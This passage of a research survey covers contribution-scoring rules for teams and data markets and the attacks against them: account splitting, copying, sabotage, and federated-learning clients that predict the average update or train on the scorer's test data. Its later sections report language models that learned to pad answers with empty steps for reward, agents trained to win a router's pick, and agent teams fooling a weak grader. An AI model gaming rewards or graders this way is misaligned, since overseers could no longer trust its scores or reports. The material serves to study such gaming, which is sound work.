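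Linking too many units can also create an attack that didn't exist before. Because clusters form through chains of links, two unrelated datasets can end up in the same cluster merely because both resemble a third. Suppose A and B hold unrelated data worth the same amount, so splitting its data across accounts would earn A nothing extra under the ordinary Shapley value. If the operator wrongly puts them in one cluster and divides its score equally among accounts, A can raise its share of the cluster from 1/2 to 3/4 by registering three accounts. Burnat and Davidson saw the same effect in simulations.

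An operator also can't use content to detect an owner who splits a dataset into parts that don't overlap, because no two parts look alike. If the operator scores each account's data as a block, it needs evidence about ownership, such as linked accounts, licences or identity checks. Otherwise, it can score small units and add up each owner's total, as in the Faithful Group Shapley Value. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining this method with clustering, so that clustering handles copies and adding up handles regrouping. If most units are unique, however, there are nearly as many clusters as units, and scoring takes much more computation.

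Their guarantees cover only payments. If the operator pays according to the representatives but trains the final model on the raw submissions, duplicates can still distort the model.

### Giving up symmetry or Shapley's other conditions

Yokoo and colleagues also looked for a rule that stops agents from hiding skills, as well as from splitting and merging. Their anonymity-proof core adds a requirement from game theory that no group of agents could do better by leaving and working alone. The operator must choose such a division for every set of skills that agents might declare, with the divisions chosen so that no agent gains by declaring fewer skills.

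In the job that needs skill a and either b or c, one such choice credits the owner of a with the whole result, whatever else the agents declare. An agent with both b and c gets no credit whether or not it hides c, so it has no incentive to hide it. But this choice gives no credit for b or c, even though the job needs one of them.

In many games no such choice exists. Suppose any two of three skills suffice for a job worth 1. Each pair could earn 1 by leaving, so each pair must get at least 1. Adding the three pairs counts every skill twice, so the three skills together would need at least 1.5, but the job is worth only 1. Yokoo and colleagues therefore define a version that always exists. It lets groups get less than they could earn alone, but keeps the shortfall as small as possible. In this job, giving each skill 1/3 leaves every pair 1/3 short. Agents still can't gain by splitting, merging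 or hiding, but two of them could earn more by leaving the team.

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, keep efficiency and drop the requirement about leaving. The operator lists every skill anyone might have and computes the Shapley values for the full list once. When agents declare some of these skills, the operator divides the result in proportion to those fixed values. In the job that needs a and either b or c, the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. An agent holding b and c gets 1/3 if it declares both. If it hides c, its share falls to 1/5, because the declared skills have values of 2/3 and 1/6.

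The rule violates three of Shapley's conditions whenever some skills on the list are missing. It violates symmetry because a gets 4/5 when only a and b are present, even though both are indispensable. Additivity holds only when the agents declare every skill on the list. The null-player condition also fails, and Ohta and colleagues prove that no efficient rule for skills can satisfy it and also prevent agents from hiding skills.

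The proof uses four skills and a job that needs either both a and b or both c and d. Suppose one agent holds a, b and c, and another holds d. If the first agent hides c, d becomes useless and gets nothing under the null-player condition, so the first agent gets the full result of 1. To remove the incentive to hide c, the rule must give a, b and c a total of at least 1 when all four skills are present. The same argument applies to each of the four sets of three skills. Adding the four requirements counts each skill three times, so the skills must get at least 4/3 in total, which is impossible because the result is only 1. Under the anonymity-proof Shapley value, all four skills have equal fixed values, so when only a, b and d are present, d gets a third of the result even though it contributes nothing.

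Ohta and colleagues measured how much the rule differs from the ordinary Shapley value in random games with 3 to 12 skills. On average, about a tenth of the result went to different skills. Three alternative rules that also prevent hiding differed more from the Shapley value.

The fixed values reward agents for declaring more skills, so an agent can again gain by listing copies. Suppose a job needs skill b and any one of three identical files, so the fixed values are 3/4 for b and 1/12 for each file. If A and a rival each list one file, each gets 1/11 of the result. If A lists a second copy, its share rises to 1/6. Ohta and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every skill is unique. Sabotage can also raise an agent's share. In the job that needs a and either b or c, the owner of b raises its share from 1/6 to 1/5 by putting the owner of c out of action. The gain is much smaller than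 under the ordinary Shapley value, where the same sabotage tripled its share.

### How much stopping false names can cost

Cost-sharing rules give a clearer measure of what is lost by preventing the use of false names. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) studies services that cost the same however many people use them and whose provider can exclude people, such as an online subscription platform. Users report what the service is worth to them, and the provider decides who gets access and what they pay.

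The Shapley value mechanism admits the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. Suppose a service costs 1 and is worth 1.2 to one user and 0.3 to each of two others. An equal share among all three would be 1/3, which is too much for the two others, so the first user pays the full 1 and gains 0.2. If the first user adds a fake account, the share falls to 1/4 and everyone joins. The first user then pays for two accounts, 0.5 in total, and gains 0.7.

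This manipulation benefits the user who does it, but it also leaves the other users better off. Economists judge a mechanism by its social cost, which is the cost of the service plus the value lost by the people the mechanism excludes. In the example, the social cost is 1.6 without the fake account and 1 with it.

Mazorra proves that preventing false names altogether can lead to a much higher social cost than tolerating them. The theorem covers mechanisms that use no randomness, ignore names, never charge users more than the service is worth to them, give them no reason to lie or use false names, and meet a technical continuity condition. If such a mechanism also always covers the cost of the service, its social cost can be more than (n + 1)/2 times the lowest possible for n users, or 5.5 times for ten users. Under the Shapley value mechanism, social cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n times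 the lowest possible, or about 2.9 times for ten users. Mazorra proves that this limit still holds when users add fake accounts, provided that they avoid any strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another.

These results concern who pays for a service, so they don't carry over directly to dividing credit. For example, when a seller copies a file, its gain is simply the rival's loss. But an operator who cares mainly about the team's result can likewise ask how much false names harm that result, as well as whether agents gain by using them.

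### Paying in proportion to verified input

If the operator can verify each account's input, such as computing power or hours worked, the simplest rule that stops both splitting and merging is to divide the final result in proportion to input. This rule ignores the rest of the team value function. An owner of 30% of the input gets 30% of the result, no matter how many accounts they use.

Under mild assumptions, no other rule based on input prevents agents from gaining by splitting or merging. Suppose a rule doesn't depend on names, never gives a negative score, always divides the whole result, and prevents such gains. If all of an agent A's teammates merge, their total score can't change. If it rose, they would gain by merging, and if it fell, the merged account would gain by splitting. Because the rule divides the whole result, A's score can't change either, so it depends only on A's input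 and the total input.

Under a rule that resists account splitting, an owner must get the same total score from one account as from two that share the same input. Ten accounts with a tenth of the input each are interchangeable, so each gets a tenth of the result. An owner of three tenths must then get three tenths, and the same reasoning works for every other fraction. Economists have similar results for claims problems, such as dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved one in 2019 for the rewards that a blockchain pays to the miners who maintain it.

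This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the rule isn't symmetric in Shapley's sense. In the job that needs a, b and c, an agent with two of the skills gets 2/3 if each skill counts as one unit of input, even though its partner is just as indispensable. The rule also violates the null-player condition, because it counts useless input as much as useful input.

Suppose A works 2 hours and B works 4 hours on the program that passes 12 tests. Proportional division gives A 4 and B 8. If A logs 2 more hours without achieving anything, both get 6. A can also gain by locking the shared files. If B then logs only 2 hours and the team passes 10 tests, A gets 5 instead of 4. Proportional division suits input that is hard to fake and equally useful whoever supplies it. Computing power in mining comes close to meeting both conditions. Data doesn't, because a seller can double its input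 by listing the same 100 examples twice.

### Team rewards, verified identities and secret scores

Some defences avoid individual scores or restrict what agents can do and know. An operator can give every agent the full team result as its score. Sabotage then never raises an agent's score, because the score rises only when the team does better, and teaching a teammate raises it as much as any other work of equal value to the team. Equal division has the same advantage, but under both rules an agent can gain by registering as several agents. If every agent gets the full result of 12, A gets 24 by registering twice.

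Verified identities close that gap, because if every account belongs to a different person or firm, nobody can split or list copies under several names. Dividing the result equally then prevents all the manipulations in this report, provided that v counts all the work. But the scores no longer measure what any agent contributed, and agents can still free-ride.

Burnat and Davidson cite a 2002 argument by the computer scientist John Douceur that a distributed system can't prevent multiple identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. An identity check relies on such an authority, and a fee per account uses money as the scarce resource. As the calculation for indispensable agents showed, a fee high enough to deter a second account can use up most of the result's value. Identity checks reduce honest providers' privacy, and they don't stop an owner from recruiting real people to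 register parts of its data, or two agents from working behind one verified account.

Operators can also keep the scores secret, as Ebrahimi and colleagues do with their teams of language-model agents. After each question, the system multiplies an agent's credibility by 1 + η × contribution × reward, where η is the learning rate and the reward is negative if the team's answer was bad. An agent that contributed a lot to a bad answer therefore loses more credibility than one that contributed little. An agent that knows this formula can work out, even without seeing any scores, that it should appear to contribute a lot on easy questions and little on hard ones.

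Secret scores can also leak through the system's behaviour. In one team structure that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested, agents form a chain ordered by credibility and exchange messages only with their neighbours, so an agent whose neighbours change could infer that its rank has changed. In the main experiments, three of five agents tried to mislead the team by inserting subtle errors. Using credibility scores generally raised accuracy. This shows that the scores can help against agents that give bad answers, but not that secrecy stops agents that want high scores.

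In training, secrecy offers even less protection, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever earned a high score, whether or not the model sees the score. Cheng and colleagues' models learned to write empty answers this way. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, since an honest agent can't dispute a score it never sees.

### The rules compared

In the table below, "proof" means that the manipulation can't raise the manipulator's score under the stated conditions. An arrow marks a counterexample and shows the manipulator's score before and after. The sabotage column mostly uses A's rewrite of the shared module. The baseline v(B) is measured after the sabotage, since measuring it beforehand removes the gain.

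For effort shifting, the table assumes that v counts all the work. A can spend an hour teaching B, which adds three tests to both B's result and the pair's, or improving its own code, which adds one test. An arrow means that A scores more for the less useful choice, except under proportional division, where A logs idle hours instead. If v leaves out part of the work, every rule that depends on v can reward neglecting that part.

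| Rule | Splitting | Replication | Merging | Sabotage | Effort shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 5 → 6.5 | 5 → 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 → 12 | Proof | 0 → 1 (two owners of the same file) | 6 → 9 | 6 → 7 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | Proof for two accounts; 1/2 → 3/4 for three | Proof | Proof for two agents; 3/8 → 1/2 for three | 5 → 6.5 | 5 → 6 |
| Robust Shapley value | 1/2 → 2/3 | Proof, with diminishing returns | 1/3 → 1/2 | 5 → 6.5 | 5 → 6 |
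| Shapley value over resources | Proof | 1/2 → 2/3 | Proof | 5 → 6.5 | 5 → 6 |
| Quotient Shapley value, accounts scored whole | Proof with evidence of ownership; otherwise 1/2 → 2/3 | Proof if clusters and shares stay the same; otherwise 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 5 → 6.5 | 5 → 6 |
| Anonymity-proof core, where it exists | Proof | Unknown | Proof | 5 → 6.5 (if agents split the surplus equally) | 5 → 6 (same assumption) |
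| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | Proof | 1/11 → 1/6 | Proof | 1/6 → 1/5 | Unknown |
| Proportional to verified input | Proof | Proof if copies don't count as input; otherwise 1/2 → 2/3 | Proof | 4 → 5 | 4 → 6 |
| Equal division | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 | Proof | Proof, for a fixed list of agents | Proof |
| Full team result to every agent | 12 → 24 | 12 → 24 | Proof | Proof | Proof |

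## Simulated attacks on contribution scores

Proofs and worked examples assume a team value function, but researchers have also trained real models, programmed one participant to manipulate its score, and measured what it gained. Most of these participants supply data, either by handing over training examples or by training a shared model on examples they keep private. Because the researchers write the manipulation, the results show how much it gains but not whether anyone would think of it.

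### Splitting and copying in a data market

Burnat and Davidson built a simulated data market called DataMarket-Gym. In the main experiment, eight providers each own 60 examples, and a simple classifier learns to sort examples into four categories. The value of a group of providers depends on how accurately the classifier sorts 200 other examples after training on that group's data. One provider manipulates and the other seven are honest. The researchers repeated each attack in 50 randomly generated markets.

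The manipulator divides its examples among three accounts without overlap, enters exact copies under extra accounts, enters copies with small random changes, or mislabels some of its examples. The table shows the average manipulation gain.

| Attack | Equal division | Equal pay per example | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way split | 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
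| Exact copies | 2.39 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.70 |
| Near-copies | 2.39 | 1.77 | 0.40 | 1.74 | 0.70 |
| Wrong labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.26 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Splitting into two accounts multiplied a provider's Shapley score by 1.37, and splitting into four multiplied it by 1.78. If all eight providers had been indispensable, the factors for two, three and four accounts would have been 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91. Splitting raised the score less than this because the simulated providers draw their data from the same source and can partly replace each other. The gains hardly changed with six providers instead of eight, or with categories that were easier or harder to tell apart. In these variations, copying multiplied the score by 1.69 to 1.81, and splitting by 1.50 to 1.76.

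Equal pay per example resists splitting but not copying, as the theory predicts. A provider that copies each of its 60 examples once raises its share from 60 of 480 to 120 of 540, which is 1.78 times its honest share.

The manipulator lost from every attack under the raw Banzhaf value. But the experiment did not include rescaled Banzhaf scores, so the 0.70 figure is weak evidence about cases where an operator has a fixed sum to pay out.

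The leave-one-out results are too noisy to interpret. The average ratio of 0.41 has a standard error of 0.36, so it could easily have come out near 1. With eight providers of similar data, removing one barely affects the model, so the honest score is probably close to zero, and dividing by it makes the ratio vary widely.

### Grouping suspected copies

Burnat and Davidson's defence groups suspected copies and scores each group as one contribution. The operator linked two examples when their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in exact proportion, was at least 0.99. The defence reduced the gain from copying from 1.74 to 0.96, but left the gain from a three-way split, whose parts don't overlap, at 1.61. Grouping removed that gain only when the researchers told the operator who really owned each account.

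A lower threshold catches more disguised copies but also links honest providers whose data look alike. The gain from near-copies was 0.96 with a threshold of 0.95 or more and 1.25 with a threshold of 0.85, still lower than with no defence. For the three-way split, a threshold of 0.85 raised the gain from 1.60 with no defence to 1.84, because the operator had merged unrelated providers and divided each group's score equally among its accounts.

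The researchers then gave the operator perfect ownership information and deliberately corrupted it. In the table, the manipulator uses near-copies, which gain 1.71 without any defence.

| Share of links wrongly added | Gain | Share of true links missed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 5% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 10% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 20% | 1.02 |
| 40% | 2.46 | 40% | 1.13 |

Merging unrelated providers did far more harm than overlooking copies. Part of the harm came from dividing each group's score equally among its accounts. In a separate run with 20% wrong links, dividing the score in proportion to the number of original examples each account held reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. The simulation supplies the ownership records that this method needs. The simulated mistakes are also random, whereas a real operator would tend to confuse the same providers repeatedly.

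Burnat and Davidson repeated the near-copy attack on photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and news articles from AG News. They used four providers with 50 examples each and ten runs. Existing neural networks turned each photograph or article into a list of numbers, and the operator compared the lists.

| | Photographs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gain under the Shapley value, no defence | 1.07 | 1.72 |
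| Thresholds that brought the gain to 1.00 | 0.90 and above | 0.90 and below |
| Similarity of a typical near-copy to its original | at least 0.9998 | about 0.92 |

Strict thresholds worked for photographs but failed for articles, where the gain reached 1.78 at thresholds of 0.95 and above. The results differ because the vectors that represent articles are much shorter than those for photographs. The random change that turns an example into a near-copy has a length of about 0.4 in both cases. An article's vector has length 1, so the change is relatively large and a threshold of 0.95 misses the copy. A photograph's vector has a length of about 28, so the copy stays almost identical to the original. Of the thresholds tested, only 0.90 suited both.

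Copying photographs gained little even without a defence, probably because rivals held different data. Each photograph provider held one category, while the researchers distributed the articles among providers at random.

The researchers also devised a way to predict usable thresholds before any attack. The lowest is where chains of links stop joining different providers, and the highest is where near-copies start to escape grouping. On a new set of photographs, STL-10, the method predicted that any threshold from 0.78 up would work. The measured gain was 2.00 at 0.65 and below, 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 up. The plain Shapley value also gave a gain of 1.00 there, so the test shows that the method can predict when grouping would create a gain, but not that grouping at those thresholds removes one. To predict the upper limit, the operator must also know how much the manipulator changes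 its copies.

### Logos, patients and participation fees

Lee and colleagues tested splitting on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They adapted it to the logos of four brands, using 30 images of each. A group's value was the likelihood that a model adapted to its images would produce 20 given pictures for a prompt such as "A logo by Google". Each brand's Shapley value then set its share of a royalty.

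The researchers next entered Google's and Sprite's images under two accounts each, one with 20 images and one with 10. Although the images were the same as before, Google's and Sprite's shares rose substantially and the other brands' shares fell. Google and Sprite now received larger shares than Vodafone even for pictures that the model drew when asked for a Vodafone logo. When the researchers scored each image individually and added up the scores for each brand, the split had no noticeable effect on the shares.

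Scores can also depend on grouping when nobody is manipulating them. Lee and colleagues used records of 442 people to predict how their diabetes would progress, and grouped the people in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. When each group counted as one player, the young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked as the most valuable age group under at least one grouping. When individual scores were added up instead, the young ranked first every time. An operator who sees a provider's score change after a regrouping therefore can't conclude that the provider intended the change.

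Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) proposed an earlier defence against copying in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. Participants in their market cannot sell data without also buying a model. Each participant submits data and a task, receives a model trained on the pooled data, and pays for the improvement over the model it could have trained alone. The market then divides these payments using a Shapley value that counts what the model is worth to each member.

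Suppose a model trained on A's data alone is worth 0.3, as is one trained on B's data alone, and a model trained on both is worth 0.8. Joining the market improves each participant's model by 0.5, so each pays 0.5, and the market returns 0.5 to each. If A then opens a second account with a copy of its data, all three accounts pay 0.5, and the market has 1.5 to divide. A's two accounts pay 1 and receive 0.67 in total, so copying costs A 0.33. Unlike a flat fee per account, this payment leaves the honest participants in the example no worse off.

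The proof assumes that a copy doesn't change the trained model and that data becomes more useful when combined with more data. The second assumption is the opposite of diminishing returns, though Ohrimenko and colleagues note that the result can hold without it. They report that common machine-learning models approximately satisfied their assumptions and that their experiments confirmed that the market resists copying. One limit of the market is that it excludes sellers who don't want a model.

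### Getting credit for predicting the average

In federated learning, several clients, such as banks or hospitals, train one model without showing each other their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model. The server averages the updates to make the next model. The server can score a client by testing the model with and without the client's update, or by measuring how similar the update is to the average.

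*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first attack on these scores. The attacking client mostly ignores its own data. It keeps the models from the last few rounds, uses them to work out how the average update has been changing, and sends its prediction of the next average as its own update. If the prediction differs from the last update by more than the model moved in the last round, the client treats it as unreliable and sends the last average with a little noise instead. On one image model, the prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

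The attacker has to know how the server scores clients, but it never sees the scores, the other clients' data or the server's test data. Xu and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, 60 rounds, three image datasets and five scoring methods. They chose the client with the lowest honest score as the attacker, because a client ranked near the top can't rise much. The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10 under two of the methods.

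| How the data differ between clients | Scored by accuracy | Gain | Scored by similarity to the average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.099 → 0.105 | 1.06 | 0.096 → 0.192 | 2.00 |
| In amount | 0.086 → 0.106 | 1.23 | 0.045 → 0.196 | 4.35 |
| In number of categories | 0.079 → 0.115 | 1.46 | 0.096 → 0.189 | 1.97 |

Scoring by similarity to the average is vulnerable to this attack because an update equal to the average gets the highest score. The client can raise its score further by multiplying its update by 2.5, which pulls the average towards that update. When clients held different amounts of data, this increased the client's share from 0.196 to 0.212.

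The attacker also climbed from last place to first or second in all six cases. But under accuracy scoring the clients' honest scores lie close together, so the climb added as little as 0.6 percentage points to the attacker's share of the total. An operator who pays by rank would lose more to this attack than one who pays by share.

The attack hardly reduced the shared model's accuracy, which ended between 1.4 points lower and 3.8 points higher than with an honest client across all the datasets and scoring methods. Most of the larger improvements came when clients' data covered different numbers of categories. Xu and colleagues explain that the attacker's poor data no longer influenced the model, while the attacker's prediction drew on the other clients' better data.

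The attacker's score rose, and sometimes the team's result rose too, which by itself would not count as gaming. But the team would probably have done about as well without the attacker, because a prediction of the average adds little that the average doesn't already contain. The attacker received credit for the other nine clients' work.

Xu and colleagues tested five existing tools for spotting harmful clients, and all did worse than random guessing. The attacker's update imitates an ordinary one, so when clients had similar data, a tool that flags the most unusual updates picked the attacker only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random guess among ten clients.

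### Training on the scorer's own test

The attacker in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) knows much more. It has the server's test data and sees the other clients' updates before the server combines them, so it can adjust its own update to get the highest possible score. The researchers call this a worst case, but a client could carry out this attack by hosting the server or by getting the updates from the network provider.

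Ten runs of the attack used five clients and ADULT, a tabular dataset. The server scored clients by leave-one-out or by a fast approximation of the Shapley value. The table shows how much the attacker's score rose when it attacked in several rounds.

| Clients' data | Scoring rule | Rise in score | Rise relative to honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Leave-one-out | 0.0037 | 2,120% |
| Similar | Approximate Shapley value | 0.0044 | 236% |
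| Different | Leave-one-out | 0.0078 | 3,862% |
| Different | Approximate Shapley value | 0.0198 | 39% |

The percentage increases for leave-one-out are very large because the honest scores were tiny, around 0.0002. They are also unstable, with a spread of 1,556 percentage points around the 2,120%. The value of such a rise depends on how the operator pays. At a fixed price per point, a rise of 0.0037 might be worth almost nothing. But if the operator divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, five clients with honest scores of 0.0002 each receive 20% of the money. If one client's score rises to 0.0039 and the others stay the same, that client receives 83%.

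The attack also lowered the shared model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Pejo and colleagues therefore question whether it is an attack at all. They conclude that the client deserves the higher score because its update was better by the agreed measure.

That conclusion depends on whether the model also improved on data the server doesn't hold. Suppose the model gets 80 of the server's 100 test cases right, and 80% of new cases. An attacker with the test data can train the model on the answers to ten of the cases it got wrong, which raises the test result to 90 while performance on new cases stays at 80%. This is the same as shifting effort onto scored work, and the credit is undeserved. If the model instead learned something general from the test data, it would also improve on new cases, and the attacker would have contributed useful data, although the data belonged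 to the server. The experiment can't distinguish the two possibilities because the attacker trained on the data that determined its score. An operator could distinguish them with a second test set that no client has seen.

### Lowering a rival's score

Pejo and colleagues also programmed a client to lower a chosen rival's score while limiting the damage to the model in each round. The attack needed only 1 to 3% of the test data. It had little effect on ADULT when the clients' data were similar, because an update that lowers one client's contribution then lowers everyone's. When the clients' data differed, the rival's leave-one-out score fell by 0.26 and its approximate Shapley value by 0.05. The paper lists the relative drops as 263% and 0.9% under a heading that multiplies by 100, and these percentages match the absolute drops only with that factor. On this reading, the rival lost about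 90% of its Shapley value, and its leave-one-out score fell far below zero.

The attacker's own score fell by more than the rival's in every case, so a client that wants a larger payment would not do this, though one that wants a competitor to leave might. After several rounds, the damage to the model also built up enough for an operator to notice.

A's rewrite of the shared module lowered what B could do without A. In a single round of federated learning, however, the attacker can't change the update its rival sends, so the rival's value without the attacker stays the same. The attacker can only worsen the results of groups it belongs to, which lowers its own marginal contribution.

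Clients can also inflate their scores by overstating what their data is worth, without any extra accounts. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which Burnat and Davidson cite, shows this for leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores.

Honest scores in such systems can be too noisy to reveal a modest gain from manipulation. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients image data with increasing numbers of wrong labels, from none for one client to entirely random labels for another. The approximate Shapley values of these two clients were 0.203 and 0.189, with a spread of about 0.03 between repeats. A method that hardly distinguishes correct labels from random ones would not show a manipulation gain of 1.05.

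### Attacks that an agent would have to find

Burnat and Davidson describe their attacks as templates, not as the best choices of a manipulator that weighs gains against drawbacks. A more skilled provider might gain more than 1.74, and one that doesn't know about the attacks might never try them. The attacks also require very different amounts of knowledge. Splitting a dataset requires only extra accounts. Predicting the average requires knowing the scoring method and having the last few models, which every client receives. Training on the scorer's test requires the whole test set and everyone else's updates. An agent seems most likely to discover the attacks that require the least knowledge, but none of these experiments let an agent search for attacks.

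The honest participants don't respond to the manipulation either. In the earlier example with a learning curve, A's gain from splitting disappeared once B split as well. A simulation with one manipulator and seven honest providers can't show what happens in a market where every provider manipulates.

The arithmetic of splitting applies to any list of accounts, whether they hold data or write code. The measured gains may not carry over to agents, because an agent reads its teammates' messages and can change their files, while Google's logos stay the same whoever else is in the market. A second copy of a dataset also usually teaches a model nothing new, but a second copy of an agent may catch errors that the first one missed, so the pair may honestly earn more. Grouping by similarity would be riskier with agents too. Two honest agents that run on the same language model may write nearly identical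 text, and merging them would repeat the mistake that did the most damage in DataMarket-Gym.

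## Experiments with AI agents rewarded by credit

In the simulated attacks, researchers wrote the manipulation and the participant only carried it out. Other researchers have tied a language model's reward to a credit rule and observed what the model did. Some models learned during training to raise their scores without doing better work, although nobody had told them to. Prompted agents have also exaggerated their claims, sometimes after the prompt allowed it. In one experiment, agents could have misstated their contributions, but the researchers did not test whether they would.

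### Models that learned to pad their answers

The clearest cases of learned manipulation involve models that earn credit for each step of an answer. These models work alone, so padding an answer with extra steps doesn't take credit from a teammate, but an operator could score a team's steps in the same way.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on difficult mathematics problems. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and added a score for each step from a second model, which estimated whether the step was correct. The trained model was less accurate than a copy rewarded only for the final answer, and its answers became longer, with many more steps.

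In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The first five steps of its answer named stages of a solution, such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", without carrying them out. Each earned a reward between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78. Later steps contained only an emoji, "ready" or "nothing", and earned 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. Each meaningless step earned little, but the model could keep adding more, and the whole answer earned 146.42.

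To confirm that the scoring caused this, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand, either adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle. The padded versions earned far more reward than the originals. Subtracting a penalty for length did not fix this, and dividing the reward by length failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

They then tried two other changes. The first subtracts a threshold from every step score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the five opening steps in the example score zero, and the three filler steps lose 0.30, 0.38 and 0.37. Extra steps can therefore never raise the total. But an answer with no steps also scores zero, the highest step credit, so training still needs the reward for a correct final answer.

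The second change bases credit on the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the scores in between cancel when the credits are added up, much as with progress credit. Both changes made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With a suitable reward, training improved every model that Gao and colleagues tested.

When Cheng and colleagues summed step scores, their models learned a different kind of padding, in which they planned without solving the problem. Each step's credit was its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one wrong answer of nine steps, the three planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. With the method that approximates the minimum step score, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step received the lowest, −0.32.

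Checking final answers did not fully remove the problem. Cheng and colleagues also found that training could collapse within five updates when the model wrote long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. Some later methods combine step rewards with checks of the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a code generation method that bases the step reward on the result of running the code. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends using the lowest step score, because a few good steps then cannot make up for a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an August overview, still warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

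### Rewarding only the agent that the router picks

In a team where a router chooses one agent's answer, the operator may reward only that agent. Ben-Gal and Tong call this winner-take-all and prove that it trains each agent to get picked.

With two agents, let U₁ be agent 1's expected reward from having its answer picked, and let U₂ be the same for agent 2. The router always uses one of the two answers, so the team's expected reward is U₁ + U₂. Winner-take-all changes agent 1 in the direction that raises U₁, rather than the direction that raises U₁ + U₂. The error in the training signal is therefore the effect of agent 1's change on U₂, with the sign reversed. With more agents, it is the effect on all the competitors' rewards combined, again with the sign reversed.

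Suppose agent 1 answers 60% of questions correctly and agent 2 answers 80% correctly. The router can't tell which answers are right and picks each agent half the time. Agent 1 then learns to write more confidently, without becoming more accurate, and the router picks it 80% of the time.

| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| After | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

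Agent 1's manipulation gain is 1.6. Agent 1 gains 0.18, agent 2 loses 0.24 and the team loses 0.06, so training would discourage the confident tone if both agents received the team's reward.

The bias disappears when the router ignores the content of the answers, because an agent then can't influence its chance of selection. In their nine-agent experiment, Ben-Gal and Tong used a router that picked an agent at random, so winner-take-all, shared reward and a measure of each agent's contribution all pushed training in the same direction on average. They compared how noisy these signals were, and the experiment could not show gaming.

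Each team had three untrained agents in one role and three copies of an agent in each of two other roles. The copies started with the same weights and received the same questions, but each learned from a different signal. Comparing copies within a team removed the effect of differences in luck between teams. The researchers trained 21 teams on grade-school mathematics problems at five learning rates, which set how much each update changes the model.

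At the three lower rates, the copy with contribution credit beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of these rates, 4 of the 10 copies with shared reward became clearly worse than an untrained agent, while none of the copies with contribution credit did. The copy with contribution credit also beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Winner-take-all did better than shared reward on average, as one would expect, because its signal was less noisy and the random router had made it unbiased.

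The evidence that winner-take-all harms a team is mostly mathematical. In eight small simulated systems whose training Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate exactly, winner-take-all always did worse than shared reward. They also tried to measure the bias in language models, using a router that had learned to judge answers, but couldn't distinguish it from noise. They did not observe a language model learning to attract a router in any of these tests. They also leave open what happens in large pools, where one agent can hardly influence the router but all of them together might.

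### Teams that share a weak grader's score

A team can also raise its total score by fooling the grader. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford course, Park asks whether the way the team divides that score affects how much it fools the grader.

Three language-model agents with 8 billion parameters each discuss a programming problem in a group chat and submit code. Their instructions describe the chat as private, but a weaker model with 3 billion parameters reads everything and gives the team a score from 0 to 1. This grader never sees the tests that check whether the code works. Park ran them separately and kept the results out of training. The grader overrates the team by the difference between its average score and the share of programs that pass.

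Park compared three rules for giving credit. In the first, every agent receives the full score. In the second, an agent receives the change in the score when Park replaces only that agent's contribution with a newly generated one. In the third, the grader gives each agent its own grade. The table shows the averages from five training runs per rule, measured on 50 problems that the agents had not trained on.

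| Rule | Programs that pass | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Full score to every agent | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| A separate grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly eliminates the gaming. The gap under counterfactual credit is 0.22 smaller than under the full score, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference. This is fairly strong evidence for five runs, but some of the gap has a simpler explanation.

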